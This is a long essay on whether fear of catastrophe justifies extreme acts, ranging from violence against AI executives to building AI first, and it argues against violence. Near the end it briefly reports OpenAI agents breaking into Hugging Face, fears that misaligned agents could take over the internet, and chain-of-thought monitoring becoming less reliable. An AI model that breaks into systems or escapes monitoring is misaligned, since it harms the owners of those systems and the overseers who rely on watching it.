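Very few people who fear a catastrophe hurt anyone because of it, even in apocalyptic movements. But most of them could follow the argument for doing so, which goes roughly like this:

1. The catastrophe is near.
2. Preventing it outweighs any ordinary harm.
3. This act would help to prevent it.
4. Nothing milder would.
5. So the act is permitted.

People can use the belief that a catastrophe is near and likely to justify lying to the public, leaking a secret, blocking a road or killing someone. In the race argument, they use it to justify building the dangerous technology before someone less careful does. Disputes about P(doom) are mostly about whether a catastrophe is near and likely, and a person can agree that it is without accepting that such acts are justified.

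Some acts need a stronger argument than others. Lawful protest, such as a march or a petition, barely needs the argument from extreme stakes, since people may march for causes much less important than survival. Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence to make a political point, usually while accepting the punishment. It needs some justification, but if a protester who blocks an office door is wrong about the danger, other people lose an afternoon and she perhaps spends a night in jail. Violence can be justified only if every premise of the argument is true, and if one is false, nobody can undo the harm.

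### Testing the premises

An extreme act can be justified only if the catastrophe is so near that slower remedies would come too late. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade doesn't show that it is, because there may still be years for laws, treaties and research. Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year comes much closer to showing it. He responded by working from inside OpenAI's board, so even a forecast like his doesn't determine what someone should do.

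The claim that preventing catastrophe outweighs any ordinary harm seems to follow from simple arithmetic. Lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, in expectation, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive. Many philosophers reject this way of reasoning about killing. Most people think a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with the visitor's organs. But some who accept that rule would abandon it if the visitor's death would save a billion people. So if extinction really is at stake, respect for individual rights may not defeat the argument.

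People with the opposite fear can use the same premise. About 60 million people die each year. Someone who believes that superintelligence would soon cure ageing and disease could claim that each day's delay means 160,000 more deaths, and use this to justify violence against people who campaign for a pause. Anyone who wants to accept the argument for her own side just has to show that her forecast is better, and people on both sides will be sure that theirs is.

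Even someone who grants all this still has to show that the act would help, and here higher stakes don't make the case any stronger. Suppose an act has a 0.1% chance of averting a disaster and a 0.2% chance of bringing one about. If *L* is the size of the loss, the expected benefit is

(0.001 − 0.002) × *L* = −0.001 × *L*

If an act raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and eight billion lives are at stake, the expected loss is eight million lives. Counting a trillion people who would otherwise have lived in the future makes the act worse. Raising *L*, the size of the loss, makes the expected effect of an act larger but can't change it from harmful to beneficial.

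Being fairly confident that an act will help isn't enough to justify it either. Suppose a person thinks an attack on an AI company has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2. On average, the attack would raise the risk by 0.02 points. She could easily miss this because the possible benefits are direct and easy to picture, while the possible harms are indirect. Rival companies could carry on with the work. The public might associate warnings about AI with crime, and the company might become more secretive, which would make it harder for worried employees to speak up.

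Research on protest partly supports the fear of a backlash. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the US in the 1960s and estimated that nonviolent protests slightly raised white support for the Democrats, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. But in two online experiments with 2,772 people, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that radical tactics by one part of a movement increased support for its moderates, who seemed more reasonable by comparison. These experiments measured opinions about invented or unfamiliar groups, though, and greater support for moderates doesn't necessarily lead to new laws.

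High stakes do make it worth waiting to find out more, as with any desperate gamble, if the act will still be possible later.

The remaining premise, that nothing milder would work, is a claim about every alternative, including those nobody has tried. People usually support it with evidence for a much weaker claim, that milder action hasn't worked yet. The AI company employees who signed the July letter had not stopped AI development by December, but they had only been asking for five months. Stress also impairs the flexible thinking needed to come up with alternatives, so a frightened person may stop looking for other options and wrongly conclude that there are none.

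### The unilateralist's curse

Even if each person judges these premises fairly well, a large group may still produce a disaster. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the value of the act decides for everyone. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and has to decide whether to publish the discovery. If just one of them thinks that publishing would do more good than harm, the information gets out, whatever the others think.

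Suppose that an act is harmful, and that each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to take a harmful action, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 people, the chance is over 99%.

Colleagues who read the same forums and trust the same experts tend to be right or wrong together. Because their errors are not independent, the chance that someone acts is lower than the formula implies. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be only 5%, but their agreement would also be no evidence that they were right.

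Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this situation defer to the group to some extent, for instance by acting only if most of the others would approve. Even a much weaker rule, that each of the 20 must first convince one outsider, would cut the chance of the harmful act from 64% to about 5% if the outsiders were equally fallible and made independent mistakes. The rule would rarely block a good act that was fairly easy to recognise. If each person had a 60% chance of approving it, at least one of the 20 would almost certainly favour it and convince their outsider.

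Deferring to a group is risky when the whole group is biased. Employees of an AI company may all own shares in it, and a whistle-blower who waited for most of them to approve would never act. She could consult people outside the company who understand the subject and don't share its interests. The curse also affects companies. If ten of them could each release a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first.

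### When a state faces destruction

The best-known case for exceptions to moral rules comes from the ethics of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer defends a general ban on deliberately killing civilians, but allows an exception in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and far worse than ordinary defeat, and there must be no other way to resist it. Walzer thinks leaders who use the exception still do something terrible and should carry the guilt for it.

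Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. In 1940 and 1941 a Nazi victory seemed close and would have been a catastrophe for much more than one country, and Britain had hardly any other way to attack Germany. Walzer thinks bombing cities may have been defensible then. But the bombing was heaviest after the Soviet Union and the US had entered the war and the emergency had passed, so he considers most of the killing unjustified.

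The early bombing may not have been much use either. An official British study, the Butt Report, found in August 1941 that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. So even in the case chosen to show that an exception can be justified, it was doubtful that the bombing would help. The bombing also continued for several years after the justification for it had ended, because by then Britain had built the bombers and adopted the policy.

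Some critics think that Walzer allows too much. Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford University's honorary degree for Harry Truman because he had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan, held that killing the innocent as a means to an end is always murder. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady (2004) argued that Walzer favours states without good reason, because if a country may kill civilians to survive, a persecuted minority or a revolutionary group could claim the same right. Coady concluded that nobody should have it. Consequentialists think that Walzer allows too little. If saving enough people can justify killing civilians, they see no reason to limit that justification to supreme emergencies.

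A person who expects AI to kill everyone within three years could say that her emergency is graver than Britain's, and she would be right if her forecast is correct. But Britain was already at war with the one country that threatened it. Several companies in more than one country are developing advanced AI, so stopping one would leave the rest. Campaigners can also still vote, publish, strike and lobby. Walzer didn't extend the exception to private individuals in any case. He held that a person whose life is in danger may fight her attackers but may not kill bystanders to save herself.

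### Rules that hold anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for longer than almost anyone that AI could cause human extinction, defended "ethical injunctions" in a 2008 essay of that name. These are rules against certain acts that a person keeps even after concluding that breaking them would do good. He gives two reasons for them. First, people's minds are unreliable in particular ways, so someone who concludes that she should rob a bank for the greater good is more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception. Second, some kinds of act, such as deceiving oneself, occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person didn't foresee.

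His companion essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* suggests how evolution could have produced the first problem. People may sincerely believe they are seizing power to help others, while other motives lead them to use it for themselves. A would-be rescuer can't detect this by honestly examining her intentions, because they really are good.

Some made-up numbers show how strong the case for a rule can be. Suppose that frightened people consider violence in a million situations, and that it would be justified in 100 of them. They recognise all 100, but they also wrongly judge violence to be justified in 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 situations. When they conclude that violence is justified, they are right about 1% of the time, even though 99% of their judgments overall are correct.

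Yudkowsky argues that even if she includes this in her calculation before acting on the result, the same faults could affect the new calculation. Someone who has already convinced herself that humanity depends on her will probably find a reason why the statistics don't apply to her. She would do better to adopt the rule when she is calm, and not reconsider it when she is most tempted to break it.

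Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules could never have an exception. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a civilian ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. A watchman had discovered the saboteurs and let them go because he believed they were escaping from the Gestapo, and they didn't warn him. Yudkowsky notes that Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but says he can't condemn the saboteurs. His view is close to Walzer's view of the early bombing, and the two are compatible because rare exceptions could exist even if hardly anyone can be trusted to identify them.

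Deciding which rules deserve this protection is harder. A sect could use much the same argument, that people's own reasoning is unreliable, to teach its members never to question their leader. One difference is that the sect's rule stops a mistaken member from discovering her mistake, whereas a rule against killing limits what she can do to others because of it.

### Russell and the Soviet bomb

Intelligent people have accepted the argument from extreme stakes before. After Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the Soviet Union to have atomic bombs within a few years, and he thought a war between two nuclear powers could destroy civilisation. From 1945 to 1948 he argued that the West should use its temporary advantage to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy, if necessary by threatening war. He generally expected Stalin to give way. But in a May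 1948 letter he considered a war in which the Soviet army overran western Europe and most educated people there died in labour camps, and he wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and no nuclear war had followed by 2026. The world may have been lucky, so this doesn't prove the danger was small. But Russell was wrong to think the only alternatives were world government, ruinous war and submission. Deterrence and arms control treaties were also possible, though few people could have known in 1948 how they would work out. The threat might also have failed. The US had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948, so Stalin could have refused, and the war that followed would have killed millions of people to prevent one that might never have happened.

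Scholars still dispute whether Russell wanted a war or only a convincing threat, and his own account changed. In the 1950s he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted it and said he did not repent of it. He later explained that he had given the advice so casually, and with so little hope that anyone would follow it, that he soon forgot it. By the time of the interview he was president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and in 1961, aged 89, he spent a week in prison after calling for civil disobedience. Since he stood by his view ten years later, fear probably wasn't his only reason for holding it. His error looks more like a failure to imagine alternatives, which a calm person could also make.

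### Ehrlich and the famines

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* with the words "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He hoped people would choose to have fewer children, but supported compulsion if voluntary methods failed. When an Indian minister proposed sterilising all men with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the US should have used what he called "coercion in a good cause" by pressing India to go ahead and offering vehicles and surgical equipment.

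Famines killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not hundreds of millions. Farmers grew far more food, partly thanks to new varieties of wheat and rice. Women also had fewer children in most of the world, including many countries that did not use force. So Ehrlich was wrong about how near the catastrophe was and whether milder measures could prevent it.

Compulsory sterilisation would not have prevented the famine he predicted, even if he had been right about the date. Coercion seemed necessary because the famine was expected so soon, but that also left too little time for fewer births to reduce the demand for food by much. India's population was growing by about 2.2% a year. If the programme had immediately halved that rate, India would have had only about 5% fewer people to feed after five years, and most of the missing people would have been small children, who eat little. The policy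 could have made a difference over several decades, but that would also have been enough time to try something else.

India tried something similar. During a state of emergency in 1975–77, its government carried out about eight million sterilisations in a single year, and officials pressured many of the men by threatening their wages, housing or food rations. Ehrlich didn't cause this, since Indian politicians and foreign lenders had been pushing for population control for years. But public anger helped defeat the government at the next election and discredited family planning in India for a long time, which suggests that coercion can set back the cause it is meant to serve.

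Ehrlich did not recant, and in 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that the book's most serious flaw may have been that it was too optimistic about the future. As with Russell, fear is therefore an incomplete explanation. Neither man could carry out his plan himself. Each argued for it in public and needed governments to agree, which gave other people a chance to notice what was wrong with it. Russell's plan was not put into practice.

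### Who turns to radical action

Psychologists have suggested that people turn to radical action when they feel they have nothing to lose. On this hypothesis, believing that ordinary politics can work gives people a reason to avoid anything that might discredit their cause. Those who think ordinary politics is hopeless lack that reason, and may support violence even if they doubt that it will succeed.

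Nicole Tausch, Julia Becker and colleagues tested the idea in *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011) by surveying Muslims in India, Muslims in Britain and German students who opposed tuition fees. People who thought their group could achieve its goals were more willing to join ordinary protests, and tended to be less supportive of violence and other extreme actions. Anger was mostly associated with ordinary protest, while contempt for opponents was associated with support for extreme action. These are correlations, and most people who express support for violence in a survey never commit any. But the findings suggest that despair about peaceful methods is a more worrying sign than alarm about the danger itself.

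Private circumstances also seem to matter. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Arie Kruglanski (2017) examined records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the US. Those who had radical friends, or had suffered social rejection or failures at work, were more likely to have used violence. The researchers think that people who feel insignificant can use a violent cause to feel important again. Believing that the fate of humanity depends on one's own actions could also make a person feel important, though the study wasn't about people who feared AI.

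Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015) found evidence of mental illness in 32% of a sample of lone terrorists, compared with about 3% of terrorists who belonged to groups. This may be because groups reject recruits who seem unstable, or because journalists look harder for a diagnosis when an attacker had no accomplices. Very few people with a mental illness commit terrorism, so the finding doesn't help identify dangerous people.

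Scientists who worry about climate change are a better comparison for AI researchers than convicted terrorists are. Fabian Dablander and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,220 researchers in 115 countries for *Climate Change Engagement of Scientists*. About 23% said they had taken part in a legal protest about climate change and 10% in civil disobedience. People who replied probably cared more than average, so the true figures are likely lower. Those who hadn't protested often doubted that protesting would achieve anything, had no time, or feared losing their credibility.

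Dablander and colleagues propose that scientists must overcome one set of barriers to become willing to act and another to act. Their model fits poorly with the idea that alarm pushes people steadily towards extremes. Many alarmed scientists took no public action, and those who broke the law mostly did so in ways that kept attention on their arguments. Doubts about whether protest works kept some scientists from protesting, whereas in Tausch's surveys similar doubts were associated with support for extreme action. Hopelessness may therefore lead most people to withdraw and a few to take radical action, and researchers can't yet predict who will do which.

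### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters less than two hours later. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's statement supporting the federal charges, security staff there said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

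Police say he was carrying a document in three parts. One discussed the risk AI poses to humanity, under a title that referred to "our impending extinction". In another he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and urged others to attack AI executives and investors. He said he had to set an example to show he was sincere. If he wrote this, he probably was sincere, but a sincere belief in the danger is no evidence that an attack would reduce it.

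California prosecutors have charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life. The federal charges could bring up to 20 years for attempted destruction of property with explosives and up to 10 for possessing an unregistered firearm, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, Newsday (2026) reported, and the law presumes him innocent.

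In June the police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On July 8 a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors would have to show that they had enough evidence for a trial. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. He had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing that option for the time being (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

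The prosecution's account of his motive and the defence's account of his illness could both be true. A psychotic person's fears often draw on ideas from the world around him, and in 2026 warnings of extinction were easy to find. If the defence is right, though, the case is weak evidence of how a healthy person reasons from a high P(doom) to violence. Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over gunfire near Altman's home. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) treats that as a separate incident, and without evidence of a motive it would be a mistake to count it as a second attack by someone who feared AI.

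### How safety organisations responded

AI safety organisations condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

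The group has also tried to distance itself from people who break the law. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to use civil disobedience. The two founded Stop AI in 2024, which held protests at OpenAI. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and police later arrested him for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI. These are recognisable forms of nonviolent protest, even where they are illegal.

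In late 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year and remains committed to nonviolence. One alleged assault is not enough to show that civil disobedience leads to violence. The dispute could equally be evidence that a group with a firm rule against violence will exclude even a founder who challenges it.

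Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI fears, blames the warnings. She told Goldman that when prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action, and that young, anxious followers are especially vulnerable. PauseAI, by contrast, argues that frightened people will look for ways to act whatever campaigners do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

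A single attack can't settle the dispute. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, but that people whose concerns go unheard can become more extreme. The surveys by Tausch and colleagues give PauseAI some support, because people who believed in peaceful action were less inclined to support violence. They also give Weiss-Blatt some support. A campaigner who says that everyone will soon die and that politics is hopeless is telling her audience they have nothing to lose. She would probably do less harm if she made the same forecast but told them something lawful they could do about it.

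Yudkowsky, whose warnings are among those Weiss-Blatt objects to, addressed the question of violence three days after the attack in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He proposes a treaty that would restrict the specialised chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. According to a summary by Askwho Casts AI, which publishes readings of articles about AI, he argues that stopping one company, one researcher or one country's datacentre would not change where AI development is heading. If he is right, individual violence would not prevent extinction, regardless of whether it was wrong.

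Yudkowsky admits that governments would have to back such a treaty with force. Some critics think this is inconsistent with his opposition to violence. He replies that lawful force, unlike an attack by an individual, is predictable and can be avoided by obeying the law. A treaty also has to persuade many governments before it takes effect, which gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse. But a lawful threat of force can still be unwise. Under Russell's plan, governments would also have announced their ultimatum in advance, with the aim of bringing a dangerous technology under international control. The more a treaty resembled an ultimatum to a nuclear power that refused to sign, the more it would share the risks of Russell's plan.

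Stop AI also had brief contact with Moreno-Gama. The group says he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The group could hardly have given a different answer. But banning violent talk from a forum doesn't change the mind of the person who leaves, and he may then have fewer people around him who could notice that he is ill.

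## Why leaders build what they fear

Fear of AI has probably had its largest effects through people who responded by building AI. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, then started a company that trains some of the most powerful models. Both groups relied on the race argument, the claim that one should build a dangerous technology because someone less careful would otherwise build it first.

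### The premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. Whoever leads will strongly influence how dangerous it is.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would lead without us.
4. Our joining will not add more danger than our care removes.
5. So we should build it.

OpenAI's founders made most of this argument early on. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI launched, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote more gently that the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

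OpenAI's 2018 Charter said the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety would not be enough. It also recognised that the company's own participation might be dangerous. OpenAI worried that a race could leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI first.

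Anthropic's reasoning is harder to date. When it announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it emphasised research on reliable and steerable systems and said little about rivals. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some dangers appear only in the most advanced models, so safety researchers need access to those models. By January 2026, in its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic was calling its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

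The argument can lead one company after another to build AI. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and Anthropic's founders were worried about OpenAI. At most one company can be right that it is the most careful, and each one that joined to make AI safer also gave the others a new competitor to fear.

Musk started the AI company xAI in 2023. He has since given a reason that leaves out the premise about being careful. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that AI was happening whether he worked on it or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

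### When joining makes things worse

Suppose that a rival working alone would bring a 15% risk of catastrophe. If we join, both companies hurry. The risk is then 18% if we win and 25% if the rival wins, so we really are the safer builder. If each company is equally likely to win, the overall risk is

0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 25% = 21.5%

Joining has therefore made things worse. It would do so even if we were certain to win, because 18% is still more than 15%. To decide whether to start a race, we have to compare 21.5% with 15%. It is easy to miss this by comparing 18% with 25%, which shows only who ought to win a race already under way.

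More generally, let *r* be the risk if we stay out, *a* the risk if we join and win, *b* the risk if we join and lose, and *w* our chance of winning. Joining lowers the risk if

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* < *r*

The table shows how the answer changes with the numbers, all of which are invented.

| Situation | Risk if we stay out | Risk if we win | Risk if a rival wins | Our chance of winning | Risk if we join |
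|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival, and we are somewhat safer | 15% | 18% | 25% | 50% | 21.5% |
| One rival, and we are far safer | 15% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 13% |
| Several rivals are already racing | 25% | 19% | 27% | 33% | 24.3% |
| Our example makes everyone more careful | 15% | 12% | 16% | 50% | 14% |

Joining is right in the last three cases. The third may be the closest to Anthropic's position in 2021, when OpenAI and Google were already competing. But the benefit of joining in that case is small, and it disappears if our chance of winning is 25% or less. A founder who overestimated her chances, as founders often do, could easily join when she shouldn't.

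Amodei's case for Anthropic relies mostly on the last row. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he claims that a company like his could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company, which is the right comparison. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose Anthropic because of it and tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

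Some evidence supports this mechanism. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman promising that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, almost immediately after Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so. But examples of rivals copying a safety practice show only the benefit. Whether Anthropic has lowered the overall risk also depends on how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because it exists, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

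Once a company has joined the race, the same reasoning can push it to go faster. In the original example, suppose we can raise our chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping some tests, but doing so raises the risk if we win from 18% to 19%. The overall risk falls slightly, from 21.5% to 21.4%, so skipping the tests looks responsible. The rival also thinks it is the safer builder, so it does the same, and the risk if it wins rises from 25% to 26%. The odds of winning are even again, and the overall risk is now 22.5%.

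A company that was wrong to join should not necessarily leave. If the rival slowed down after we left, the risk might return to 15%. If it kept the same pace because it had other competitors, the risk might be 25%, and leaving would be a mistake. So someone can think that Anthropic should never have existed but should not close now.

### The bomb that Germany was not building

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, began largely as a race against Germany. In 1939 physicists who had fled the Nazis warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, hated the idea of using science to make a bomb. But he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one, and in early 1944 he joined the laboratory at Los Alamos.

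German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt an atomic bomb on an industrial scale, which left the Allies as the only side making a serious attempt. The Allies did not know this, and only became confident of it in late 1944, after examining captured documents. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave the Manhattan Project, and he left on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit the project on grounds of conscience. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and tested its first bomb that July.

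Rotblat wrote forty years later that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, also at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 interview that he had joined because of Germany and did not think to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

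The scientists had good evidence for their fear in 1939, even though the fear turned out to be exaggerated, so starting the project did not show distorted judgment. Feynman's later failure to reconsider looks more like a distortion, since he rejected it himself once he was calm. Continuing because of Japan can be defended, but that was a different argument, with different risks and benefits, and it needed its own decision. The scientists were not getting rich, but habit, curiosity and the pleasure of being close to success seem to have been enough to keep them working after the fear of a German bomb had gone.

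AI companies have better evidence about their rivals than the Allies had about Germany, because their rivals keep releasing powerful models. But it is harder to know what a rival would do if everyone else slowed down. *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out that researchers now justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, which was not the reason OpenAI's founders gave. The world has changed since 2015, so the new reason isn't necessarily an excuse. But a company that changes its reason should still check whether the new one supports the same conclusion, which most of Rotblat's colleagues apparently did not do.

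### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company and was supposed to put humanity's interests above investors'. Many people therefore assumed that the directors removed him because they feared what OpenAI was building, and Reuters reported that researchers had recently warned the board about a powerful discovery. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the company announced Altman's return five days after his removal.

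The evidence released since then mostly suggests that the board removed Altman for reasons other than safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in Altman's absence, said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that neither product safety nor the pace of development had caused their decision. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

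Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave her account two months later. She said that he had withheld information for years, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that on several occasions he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing WilmerHale's conclusions. The two accounts are partly compatible, because directors could lose trust in someone over what he told them about safety without thinking a catastrophe was near.

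Sutskever, who was also on the board, testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", relying heavily on material from another executive, Mira Murati. But he said the board's process was rushed and blamed this on the directors' inexperience. If so, the board removed Altman without preparing to explain the decision to the staff, even though one director had been considering it for at least a year.

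Fear of catastrophe was probably not the main cause of the crisis at OpenAI, though it may have made honesty about safety seem more important. The crisis bears on the race argument because a careful builder is safer only if someone can make it stop. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace its leader, but their decision lasted less than a week. According to Sutskever, Toner told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That view follows naturally from the Charter, but few employees agreed. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. They had also received almost no explanation for the firing, so their revolt is not clear evidence that money was the deciding factor.

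### The calls to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of both companies began to say that the race was going too fast. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went further, writing in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

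Pachocki was particularly worried about monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and its tests show that this is becoming less reliable. He thinks the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI, but he warns against using this as "an excuse for recklessness".

In his essay, he also makes the race argument with unusual frankness. He writes that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned, because its researchers believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what happened. He gives the same reason for its current work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Yet he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. These views are consistent, since each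 company can be right that it will fall behind if it slows down alone, even though all of them would be better off slowing down together. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model nine days before he published the essay.

Two days after the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he thought, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, similarly said that companies continue because of commercial pressure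 and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than many headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure it was under. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

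Later that week Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). Amodei then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would continue. He now wanted one, writing that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

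He also explained why he had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have achieved little. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from them, and another year or two might greatly reduce the risk. The argument is reasonable, but a company that always expects next year's models to be more informative could use it to put off slowing down indefinitely.

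Neither leader proposed to stop. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman wrote that pacing is not stopping, though OpenAI would not wait for Congress before slowing down. Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic could take only the first on its own, which was to let in the outside evaluators. The other two were an agreement among companies in democratic countries and one between governments, including China's. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement and said that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of his framework voluntarily.

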